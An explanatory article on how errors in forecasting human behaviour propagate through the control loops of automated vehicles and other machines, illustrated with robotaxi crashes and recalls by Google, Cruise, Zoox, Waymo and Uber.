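# Safety risks when AI systems predict how people will react

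## How a forecast of human behaviour enters a control loop

Many machines that work around people depend on a forecast of what those people will do next. A robotaxi computes how likely a pedestrian at the kerb is to step out. A robot arm at a shared workbench moves according to an assumption about where a co-worker's hands will be a second later. Engineers who design automatic flight controls assume that pilots will notice a fault and respond within a certain number of seconds. A chatbot's instructions depend on an assumption, often unstated, about how the user will carry them out. Some of these forecasts come from neural networks trained on recorded behaviour, while others are a rule or a single number that an engineer wrote down years earlier. In either case, the predictor is the part of the system that supplies the forecast, and the planner is the part that uses it to choose the machine's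 action.

A car that forecasts a gap in traffic and then drives into it changes what the drivers around the gap do next. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a left turn across oncoming traffic. Waiting, creeping forward and accelerating each draw a different response from other road users, and each leaves the car with different information and a different amount of room to recover. A misprediction (a forecast of human behaviour that turns out wrong, or that was far more certain than the evidence allowed) can do a lot of damage because the machine acts on it, people respond to the action, and the situation that the forecast described may no longer exist.

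### One turn of the loop

In the interaction loop, sensors measure where people are and how they are moving. A predictor turns the last few seconds of measurements into a forecast, a planner uses the forecast to compare possible actions, and the machine carries one out. People see what the machine does and react, and the sensors' next measurements include their reactions.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving planner that generates random variations on the car's current plan. The planner forecasts how the surrounding traffic would move under each variation and assigns each one a penalty. It then averages the variations to form a new plan, giving them weights that fall exponentially as the penalty rises. The car carries out only the first instant of that plan before the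 planner repeats the whole computation with fresh measurements.

Constant replanning is the loop's main protection against error, because new measurements replace an old forecast within a fraction of a second. But vehicles need distance to brake, and people take time to respond. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) models drivers with a reaction delay of 0.5 s. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), a simulated driving test, the planner and the cars around it update ten times a second. With that delay and update rate, a machine acts about five times before a driver's response to its first action begins to show, and until then the predictor has no evidence of how the driver reacted.

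### The people in the loop

A predictor forecasts different things depending on a person's role. Some people, such as pedestrians, other drivers and co-workers, just happen to share space with the machine. They haven't been trained to deal with it and may not have noticed it. For them, the predictor forecasts movement over the next few seconds.

A supervisor is someone the designers expect to step in, such as a pilot, a safety driver or a console operator. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a research workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that safe control systems must draw on the judgement of pilots or operators who can override them in exceptional conditions. Relying on a supervisor means forecasting that the person will notice the problem, understand it and act in time. This forecast often appears as a fixed response time in a safety analysis rather than in software,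 so it is easy to forget that it is a forecast.

When an AI system gives advice, the user is the one who acts on it. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) formally models such exchanges as a game and gives the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot suggests taking a bowl, and a few turns later the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A chatbot that allowed for this would have specified a microwave-safe bowl at the start. The harm comes through the user's own actions, some time after the advice, and the machine may never observe it. The workshop report advises designers to assume that users will make errors, game the system and put it to uses that nobody intended.

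One person can hold two of these roles. For example, a pilot supervises the automation and also reacts physically as soon as it moves the aircraft.

### Probabilities and bounds

One way predictors express doubt is by giving a probability, such as a 90% chance that a pedestrian will wait. These probabilities are useful to a planner only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. When the predictor gives 90%, the pedestrian should wait about nine times in ten.

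Calibration is useful, but it is an average, so a predictor can score well on it and still be badly overconfident in some rare situation. Ma and colleagues point out that better calibration also cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent. More data of the same kind will not remove this limit. If none of the predictor's forecasts includes a child running out from behind the van, adjusting their probabilities will not add one. Deploying the machine may also change how people behave around it (self-induced distribution shift), and so change the observed frequencies.

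The other form is an action bound, the set of human actions that a safety analysis treats as possible, without ranking them by likelihood. An engineer can use the bound to compute a reachable set, all the positions that a person or vehicle could get to within a given time, and keep the machine out of it. Bajcsy and Fisac describe bounds ranging from one that includes everything a person could do to one that excludes reckless behaviour, such as knowingly taking a harmful action. The bound is part of the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work safely. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, analysts put limits on the thrust and angle of attack that each aircraft can apply.

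Such a bound is hard to set well for people. Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*. The guarantee fails if real behaviour falls outside the bound, but a bound that is too wide makes the machine overcautious. Their example is Volvo's City Safety system, which computed the reachable set of its own car for the next 500 milliseconds and checked whether any detected object lay inside it. This worked in city driving, below 35 mph, but at higher speeds the set grows so large that the system would intervene far too often.

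### Forecasts that leave the machine out

The simplest predictors use only the recent history of the scene, $h$. They estimate $p(Y \mid h)$, where $Y$ is the person's future path, and do not take into account $x$, the path that the machine plans to take. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) points out that such a model must either average over everything the car might do or ignore interaction altogether. *INTERACT* (2026) reports that most forecasting models still work this way.

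A planner tends to be too cautious if it relies on a forecast that ignores how people will react to the planner's actions. In dense traffic, it finds no gap because the forecast doesn't account for drivers making room for a car that starts to merge. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

The remedy is to condition the forecast on the plan, $p(Y \mid h, x)$, so that each candidate action has its own forecast of how people will respond. This is circular, because the planner needs a forecast to choose a plan and the forecast needs a plan. Mustafa and colleagues avoid the problem by making a separate forecast for each sampled plan. Conditioning also lets a planner value an action for the information it brings. For example, a driver who inches forward during a merge learns from the reaction whether the next car will yield. However, conditioned forecasts can make a planner too aggressive,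 because they model the machine as a leader and everyone else as followers who will adapt to avoid a crash.

In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) traced part of that overconfidence to the training data. In recordings of ordinary traffic, a driver who accelerates into a junction has often seen the other driver begin to give way. A predictor trained on those recordings learns to associate accelerating with the other driver yielding. When it is given a plan to accelerate, it forecasts the other driver's behaviour as though that driver had known of the plan in advance.

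Tang and colleagues simulated two cars, each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car is travelling at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s, so the human would normally go first. The robot car instead accelerates at 5 m/s² up to 10 m/s, whatever the other car does. According to the forecast conditioned on this manoeuvre, the human always yields and the cars never collide. But when Tang and colleagues simulated the manoeuvre's consequences, the human car sometimes failed to yield or began slowing much later than the forecast implied, and the cars sometimes collided.

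A planner needs $p(Y \mid h, do(x))$, where $do(x)$ means that the machine follows path $x$ regardless, and the other driver learns of it only as it happens. It follows that a forecast of the driver's next half second should not depend on what the machine plans to do after that, and this is easy to check.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An accuracy score on recorded data will not show that a predictor has mistaken an association between a plan and people's behaviour for the plan's effect. Tang and colleagues argue that, on such data, a predictor conditioned on the plan always beats one that treats the plan as an intervention, because the recordings contain the association that misleads the conditioned predictor. Comparing forecasts with recorded behaviour is an open-loop test, in which people cannot respond to the machine. In a closed-loop test, the machine acts on its forecasts, and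 its actions affect the situations it faces next. The test is reactive if the people in it, real or simulated, respond to the machine.

A simulation described as reactive can still include people who don't react. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) compares planners in open-loop, non-reactive and reactive settings on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving. In the reactive setting, the other cars follow a standard formula for keeping speed and distance, but pedestrians still walk their recorded paths and don't respond to an approaching car. *nuPlan-R* replaces the formula with a learned model of other road users, which is more realistic, but that model is also a forecast of human behaviour and can be wrong.

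### Four ways an error spreads

A wrong forecast can spread through the machine's plan, through the starting point of later forecasts, through people's immediate reactions and through their habits.

A forecast first affects the machine's plan, but not every forecast error changes that plan. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers altered three driving models' internal forecasts of a nearby vehicle, either moving its forecast path so that it crossed the car's own or replacing a wrong forecast with the right one. The car's plan changed in a little over three in five cases for each model (36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64). Sometimes the plan stayed close to the correct path despite a poor forecast, which does no harm if the best action is the same either way. An unchanged plan is more worrying when the altered forecast puts a vehicle in the car's way. A bad plan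 can also commit the machine to a dangerous course before anything visibly goes wrong. In an example from Bajcsy and Fisac, a car approaching stopped traffic can accelerate without immediately hitting anything, but be unable to stop a few moments later.

The machine acts on its plan, and the next forecast starts from its new position. Recordings of competent driving contain few examples of a car that is already too close or halfway into the wrong gap, so models trained on them are weakest in the situations that their first errors create. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that training in a reactive closed loop, where a model is exposed to the results of its own mistakes, cut collision rates by up to 27.0% on one set of driving data (nuScenes) and 79.5% on a denser one (DeepScenario), compared with open-loop training. These are best cases,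 and the models were forecasting the car's own path, but the results suggest that much of the harm comes from a model's inability to recover after a first error.

People also react to what the machine does, including odd behaviour. Broaddus and colleagues mention automated cars that fail to go when another driver yields to them. They analysed a simulator study in which 50 licensed drivers met three kinds of automated car at a junction: one that always yielded, one that never did and one that imitated human yielding. In one layout, when the automated car went through first, drivers braked near the yielding and imitating cars but accelerated near the one that never yielded, apparently because it would soon be out of the way. Where nobody had clear right of way, drivers facing the always-yielding car accelerated early, waited and braked, then accelerated again. This stop-and-start driving is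 hard to forecast from a driver's past motion alone. The samples are small (eight and nine crossings for the yielding and imitating cars in the first comparison), so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its details.

Odd behaviour by driverless cars may well provoke particular crashes, but it has not given Waymo's robotaxis a higher rate of being hit from behind overall. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study *Rise of the machines* found that other vehicles ran into the back of driverless Waymos at a rate 40% lower than for human drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 serious crashes that the company reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 of those 48, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or a light, as any car would be, so strange braking probably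 wasn't the cause.

Drivers' habits around automated cars can also change over time. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) measured how much room drivers left when they changed lanes in front of another vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 m ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 m ahead of a human-driven car, and the difference remained when they compared events at similar speeds. Some drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will give way, while others may have unconsciously come to rely on its smooth braking. In either case, a predictor calibrated on traffic between human drivers will be wrong about traffic around the automated car that uses it. The shorter gaps are not clearly more dangerous, though. Gaps under 5 m were rarer ahead of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%), and in 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of it, the two cars were not getting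 closer to each other.

That comparison covers a single point in time, so it cannot show people changing. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tracked such a change, though over 36 encounters rather than months. A simulated automated car used a fixed model of how people respond and moved in front of drivers to slow them down. This worked at first. By the end, the 45 online participants, who watched an animation of the start of each encounter and picked a response from a menu, chose to pass the car more often. The 10 who drove a simulator in person made more headway against it. Those 10 had practised without the automated car until they scored at expert level, so better driving skill is an unlikely explanation for their gains. The model was roughly right about drivers at the first encounter, but it became wrong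 because drivers changed in response to the car's use of it.

### Forty-five metres

An illustrative calculation shows how little time a misprediction needs. A car travels at 17.9 m/s (40 mph). Another car, 45 m ahead, is creeping into its lane. The automated car has a latency of 0.5 s between a decision to brake and the brakes taking hold, and then slows at 6 m/s². If it decides to brake at once, it needs

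$$17.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{17.9^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 9.0 + 26.7 = 35.7 \text{ m}$$

and stops about 9 m short.

Now let the predictor forecast that the creeping car will clear the lane in time, the kind of error that preceded a Zoox robotaxi's crash in 2025. The planner holds the speed for 1 s before the forecast changes. With the latency, the car covers 26.9 m before it starts to slow, which leaves 18.1 m for braking. Its speed at the other car is

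$$\sqrt{17.9^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 18.1} \approx 10 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 23 mph. The spare 9 m was worth only half a second at full speed.

A planner's response to a forecast can make the forecast false. In this example, the planner held the car's speed at 40 mph because the forecast was that the other driver, who was creeping into the lane, would finish the manoeuvre. That may have been a fair forecast for creeping drivers in general, most of whom do finish. But this driver saw the car approaching without slowing, froze, and stopped with the front of their own car in the lane. Had the approaching car slowed early, the driver might have carried on and cleared the lane.

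Waiting for evidence would not have helped much. If the other driver takes half a second to react, the stop becomes visible at about the moment the automated car's margin runs out. To avoid the crash, the car has to brake before the other driver has done anything unusual. It will do this only if it uses a forecast conditioned on its own speed, or an action bound that includes the other driver stopping in the lane. With that bound, the car also brakes for many drivers who would have got out of the way.

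## Robotaxi crashes traced to wrong predictions

On 14 February 2016, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, was testing a Lexus SUV in Mountain View, California, with a test driver in the front seat. The car was in a wide right-hand lane and needed to move left within it to get around some sandbags while a city bus was coming up from behind. According to DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus*, the car moved out at 2 mph and its left front struck the side of the bus, which was going straight at 15 mph.

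Chris Urmson, who headed the project, said "we thought the bus was going to slow down". The test driver thought so too and didn't take over. In a statement reprinted by The Robot Report, Google guessed that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put. The bus driver had some reason to keep going, because footage described in Associated Press' *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (2016) shows little more than a car length between the bus and the vehicle ahead. Google accepted some responsibility and changed its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. The change corrects the average prediction for large vehicles, but drivers of small cars might also fail to yield.

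Most of what the public knows about later errors of this kind comes from recall filings. A company that recalls its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving, must report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Recalled cars rarely go to a workshop, because the company usually owns the whole fleet and has often installed new software before it files. The number of vehicles recalled is the number that ran the faulty software, and often only one of them crashed.

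### Cruise's left turn, June 2022

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled the software on 80 vehicles after one crash on 3 June 2022. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) gives the fullest account. A driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn, meaning that no green arrow held back oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph, where the limit was 25 mph, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns.

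As the Cruise car turned at the junction, its software predicted that the oncoming driver would turn right into the same side street, causing a severe front-end collision. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard, stopping the car partway through its turn. The other driver suddenly left the turn lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

Stopping protected the car if the other driver turned right but exposed it if the driver went straight, and continuing would have done the opposite. The damage was at the rear, so the front of the car had already crossed the other driver's path, and a few more metres might have cleared the rest. Cruise described the choice as one between two risks and said that the software "chose the one with the least potential for a serious collision". That may have been true once the car had started turning, but waiting for the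 speeding car to pass first would have been safe whichever way it went.

Cruise also argued that the other car's lane reasonably indicated a right turn. But its speed pointed the other way. Suppose that the corner had a radius of 10 m and that tyres can supply about 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The fastest possible turn is then

$$\sqrt{8 \times 10} \approx 8.9 \text{ m/s},$$

or 20 mph, half the speed at which the car was approaching. Slowing from 40 mph to 20 mph at a firm 6 m/s² takes about 20 m and a second and a half. A driver who really meant to turn would therefore have been braking hard well before the corner. The filing gives no distances and no record of the other car's braking, so it's impossible to tell whether the software had already seen enough to drop the forecast.

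It is also unclear why the driver changed lanes. They may have been using the turn lane to pass other traffic and always meant to go straight, or they may have seen the Cruise car stop across the side street and steered left to pass behind it. If so, the Cruise car's braking caused the swerve, and a forecast that left out the driver's reaction to that braking was bound to miss it. A predictor that gave more weight to speed and less to lane markings might handle the first case, but to handle the second it would have to forecast what people do when a car stops in front of them.

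Cruise responded by banning unprotected left turns across its fleet and shrinking the area where its cars operated. On 6 July it released new software with improved predictions, then gradually brought the turns back. In the short run, the ban was more dependable than the new software because it would have worked even if Cruise's engineers had misunderstood the error.

### Zoox in Las Vegas, April 2025

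A crash on 8 April 2025 shows the role of the other driver's reaction more clearly. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-10473* (2025) reproduces the account that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gave to NHTSA. An empty Zoox robotaxi was in the right-hand lane of a Las Vegas street, in clear weather, when another driver started what looked like a left turn across its path. Its software predicted that the driver would keep going. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, which would have taken it behind the other car.

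The driver instead stopped abruptly to let the robotaxi pass, and stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi braked hard but couldn't stop in time, and its front bumper and wheel hit the left front of the other car.

The wrong forecast probably led to a crash because the robotaxi steered right. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the hazard as a car that moves slowly out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. Together with the crash report, this suggests that the other car never entered the robotaxi's lane. If the robotaxi had stayed in its lane, it might well have driven past the front of the other car. Slowing down in the lane would have been safest, because it would have left room whether the other driver crossed or stopped.

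Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would proceed. NHTSA (2025) shortened this to an "inaccurate prediction" in its summary of the recall, which leaves out the important detail of overconfidence. It was reasonable to predict that the driver would complete the turn, but the system placed too much confidence in that prediction, so the planner steered towards where the car would be if its driver stopped.

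A rough calculation shows how sure a planner would need to be. Let $q$ be the probability that the other driver stops, $C$ the cost of a crash and $D$ the cost of slowing down in the lane when there was no need to. Steering behind the other car is worthwhile only if

$$qC < D.$$

If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary slowdown, $q$ must be below one in 10,000, so the predicted probability that the driver will keep going must exceed 99.99%. To support that figure at the usual 95% confidence level, engineers would need recordings of about 30,000 similar drivers, none of whom stopped. They probably couldn't collect such a record, because some drivers do stop when they see a car coming.

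Zoox found through simulation that the problem arose only at speeds above 40 mph. The crash report lists the robotaxi's speed as 11 mph, which is presumably its speed at or near contact. If so, the robotaxi had already slowed enough to lose more than nine-tenths of the kinetic energy it would have had at 40 mph. Zoox reported no injuries in its recall filing of 1 May, but in June it updated its crash report to add that the other driver had claimed injuries to the neck, back and left wrist.

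Zoox paused all its driverless operations on the day of the crash and resumed them two days later in areas where speeds stayed below 40 mph. It confirmed the cause on 11 April, tested a software update in simulation and on cars with drivers, and had installed it on every vehicle in use by 17 April. The recall covered 270 vehicles. In the filing, Zoox says only that the update addressed the issue, so outsiders can't tell whether it made the predictor less confident, made the planner more cautious or added a special rule for driveways.

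Zoox had dealt with the opposite error a year earlier, when its cars braked for collisions that weren't going to happen. In its chronology for recall 25E-019, Zoox (2025) describes two crashes in April 2024, both involving test cars with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, a car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating behind it, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of it. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly from behind and crossed from one side of the Zoox car's lane to the other. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, which caused one. Braking for every possible conflict is therefore not a complete answer to uncertain predictions, because it surprises the people behind, who expect the car to keep moving.

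### A bus with a hidden front and a pickup towed backwards

Two other recalls involved simpler prediction errors. The software misjudged how a vehicle would move, and people's reactions to the robotaxi played little part.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes how the bus pulled out from a stop in front of the car. The car's sensors detected both sections until the rear one hid the front one. The software continued to forecast the front section's motion as if it were still moving forward, and predicted that the rear section would follow it, but the bus was slowing down. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, a company blog post, puts the impact speed at about 10 mph and reports minor damage and no injuries.

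Constant replanning should have corrected the error, because the rear section of the bus was in plain view throughout. Instead, the software gave more weight to its forecast for a part of the bus that was no longer in view than to the slowing rear section directly ahead. Cruise had introduced the faulty feature on 12 January 2023 and replaced it two days after the crash. The recall covered 300 vehicles.

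On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind in that lane predicted the pickup's motion wrongly and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

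The filing does not explain how the forecast went wrong. A likely reason is that the pickup's wheels and body pointed one way while the tow truck pulled it another, so software that predicts vehicles will travel roughly where they point would get its future position wrong. Waymo updated the software in its cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, and in February it recalled the earlier version on 444 vehicles.

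Errors like these are easier to find and fix than the ones in Cruise's left turn or Zoox's crash. A towed pickup follows the same path whatever the car behind it does, so engineers can reliably check forecasts against recordings of towed vehicles. This kind of open-loop test would have been much less useful to Zoox, because a driver creeping out of a driveway may stop or keep going depending partly on the robotaxi's speed and whether it has begun to slow.

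### Rare events and other people's mistakes

Cruise and Waymo both said in their defense that the circumstances were very unusual and that another driver had broken a rule. Cruise counted one such event in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns and quoted a police finding that the speeding driver was the "party at most fault". Waymo called the towed pickup's configuration exceptionally rare and noted that the tow truck was improperly driving straight in a turn lane.

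One crash in 123,560 turns is a low rate, but one crash is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If each turn carried the same small, independent risk, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about one crash in 4.9 million turns to one in 22,000. Cruise had also been using the recalled software release for only three weeks when the crash happened, and its filing doesn't show how many of the turns came before that release. Similarly, in its defence after the bus crash, Cruise pointed to more than a million driverless miles without a similar collision, but the feature that caused the crash was only ten weeks old, so most of those miles may have been driven without it.

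Most of those 123,560 turns presumably involved no speeding car in a turn lane. Cruise did not give the useful figure, which is the share of turns that went wrong when such a car was present. If its cars had met only 20 such drivers, one crash would be an alarming rate. The crash count also leaves out any turn in which the software made the same mistake but the other driver avoided the car.

Rare situations come up more often as a fleet grows. Waymo's recall over the pickup covered 444 vehicles, while two recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488 each (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If each car drives as much as before, a situation that the smaller fleet met once a year will come up about ten times a year. The cars also run much the same software, so they tend to make the same mistake in the same place. Two human drivers who came upon the tow truck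 a few minutes apart probably would not both have hit it.

The argument from fault has some merit. All drivers have to rely on other people mostly obeying the rules, and a robotaxi that planned for every violation would hardly move. In the 2016 bus crash, an attentive human made the same wrong prediction as the software. A fleet with faults like these could also still be safer than human drivers overall. Waymo says its cars' rate of serious crashes is 95% lower than that of human drivers, according to Rivers.

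But a finding of fault settles who should pay, not whether the robotaxi could have avoided the crash. Cruise wrote that its updated software would have avoided it by taking a different path. People speed and misuse turn lanes every day, so an action bound that leaves out such behaviour doesn't describe real traffic. The argument doesn't apply at all to two of the other cases. Cruise itself called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable", and the driver in Las Vegas was giving way to the robotaxi.

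### Recalls since Las Vegas

Most later recalls by Zoox and Waymo, up to the start of December 2026, were for other kinds of fault. A few weeks after the Las Vegas crash, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move, but didn't touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes the movement to a failure to keep detecting a person lying close to the car, so the software had no one whose behaviour it could predict.

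Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers cars that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers a failure to detect heavy smoke. A flooded road prompted Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and driving at speed through freeway construction zones prompted its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

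Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026, one because its cars entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they failed to stay stopped when police gave hand signals. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which led to a collision. Waymo had no final fix for the closed-lane problem by the end of the month, so it kept its cars off freeways. Shortly before Waymo suspended freeway driving, one of its cars tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder. An engineer could reasonably describe this as a failure to understand what the police were doing and would do next, but Waymo's recall classifies it as a closed-lane problem.

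The closest thing to a new recall over wrong predictions is Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a bus could set off again after inferring that it was in the way. NHTSA is now examining whether the fix worked. Human supervision is a further issue in Avride's recall and the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, because in each case the company was also relying on a supervisor to step in.

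Predictors may still be making errors about people that don't appear in this list. Companies choose how to describe a fault, and a wrong forecast never reaches a filing if another driver compensates for it.

### What the companies' filings leave out

The admissions in these filings are probably reliable. A company has little to gain by telling its regulator that its software was overconfident, and Zoox chose that wording itself. The explanations and excuses deserve more caution, because the company that wrote them also holds nearly all the evidence.

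None of the filings gives the probabilities the software assigned to different outcomes, or a timeline showing when each forecast changed and how far apart the vehicles were. Without these, a reader can't tell a bad forecast from a reasonable one that the planner used badly. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) lists the cause as "NR", for "not reported", as do the filings on the articulated bus and the towed pickup. Zoox filled in the field, but mostly with a shorter version of its description of the defect.

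None of the filings includes a statement from the other driver, either, about what they saw and why they swerved, stopped or kept going. Such a statement is important evidence when a crash depends on how someone reacted to a machine.

This gap also weakens claims about fixes. Cruise wrote that its new software would have avoided the June 2022 crash. To test such a claim, engineers replay the situation in simulation with the new software in control. Once the simulated car behaves differently, the recording no longer shows what the other driver would have done, so the simulation has to assume it. If the driver swerved because the Cruise car stopped, the driver would have reacted differently to a car that didn't stop. Cruise did not publish the simulation or the assumption behind it.

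Zoox's chronology for its hard-braking recall covers two crashes, but when NHTSA analysed the company's data, it found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), one of the four fell outside the rules for mandatory crash reports. The counts may differ simply because the two documents used different criteria.

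Recalls are also a poor guide to how often predictions fail, because whether a company files one can depend on pressure from the regulator. Cruise wrote that NHTSA had suggested a recall notice to inform the public about the left-turn crash. Zoox argued for months that its hard braking was not a safety defect before filing a recall "in light of NHTSA's position".

### Disengagements blamed on prediction

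Reports from test drives cover many more events. California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report each disengagement, which is when the system hands back control or a person takes it. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), written for the US Department of Transportation, sorts the reports for 2022 and 2023 by cause. Prediction was the largest category, at about 24% of the disengagements with a known cause, followed by planning at 21%, and perception and general system faults at 17% each. Prediction's share rose from 19% in 2022 to 31% in 2023.

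These figures are weak evidence about crashes. Human drivers started 86% of the disengagements, sometimes purely out of caution. Companies also used different definitions of a reportable event. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and it left out the cases in which nothing bad would have followed.

The 24% figure is based on very little distinct text. Companies wrote their own descriptions, without standard categories, and often reused the same phrases. The 14,778 reports contain only 542 distinct descriptions, counting each year separately. Khan and colleagues assigned each description a category and applied it to every report with the same wording, so a single judgement could change the category of hundreds of reports. When each description is counted only once, the share for prediction falls to about 10% in 2022 and 11% in 2023. Khan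 and colleagues also caution that their categories describe what the system did badly, not the root causes.

Most of the reports also came from one company, Apple, which was testing automated cars at the time and filed about 62% of them. The study attributes 25% of Apple's reports in 2022 and 60% in 2023 to prediction. Together these make up roughly 3,400 of the 3,514 prediction disengagements in the data set, or 97%. Without Apple's reports, prediction would account for only about 2% of the known causes. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects Apple's test programme and the phrases its staff used, and it can't be applied to the robotaxis that carry passengers today.

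The category is also too broad to show how often software misjudges people's reactions. Its only entry, for incorrect estimates of other road users' behaviour or path, would cover both the towed pickup and the driver in Las Vegas. A separate category covers disengagements caused by other road users behaving badly. Zoox's reports (21 in 2022 and 4 in 2023) fall mostly into these two categories, and the choice between them depends on whether the description emphasises the software's forecast or the other driver's conduct. Cruise's left-turn crash, which involved a speeding driver, would fit either one.

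## Supervisors expected to react in time: Tempe, the 737 MAX and Avride

The human drivers who started most of California's disengagements were in the cars to catch the software's mistakes. A company that relies on such supervisors has to predict their behaviour too. Uber and Boeing both depended on such predictions, and people died when the predictions were wrong.

### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

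On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph with one operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected her 5.6 s before impact, when the car was about 107 m away.

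| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | Continued |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Alternated between stationary and along the left lane | Continued |
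| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Could no longer steer around her; suppressed braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software based each forecast on what objects of that class usually do and on how this object had moved so far. Whenever it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movement. Without that record, it usually forecast that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, it forecast that she would travel along the road, as a car or cyclist in that lane normally would, even though she was walking across the road the whole time.

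The software could have forecast a crossing from her movement alone only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so its forecasts included no prior expectation that they might be crossing. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them.

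The pedestrian's path was fairly easy to predict. If the software had simply assumed that she would keep walking in the same direction at the same speed, it would probably have predicted several seconds before impact that she would be in the car's lane. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changed, and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal. In a simulation of the crash, the new version recognised her from 88 m away and started braking more than 4 s before the original moment of impact, avoiding the collision.

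A simulation like this has to assume what the other person would have done, which was the weakness in Cruise's claim about its left turn. The assumption is safer here because the woman probably wasn't reacting to the car until about a second before impact, when video first shows her looking towards it.

### The one-second delay

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber feared that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently, and Zoox's needless braking later showed that this can cause crashes. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an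 alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

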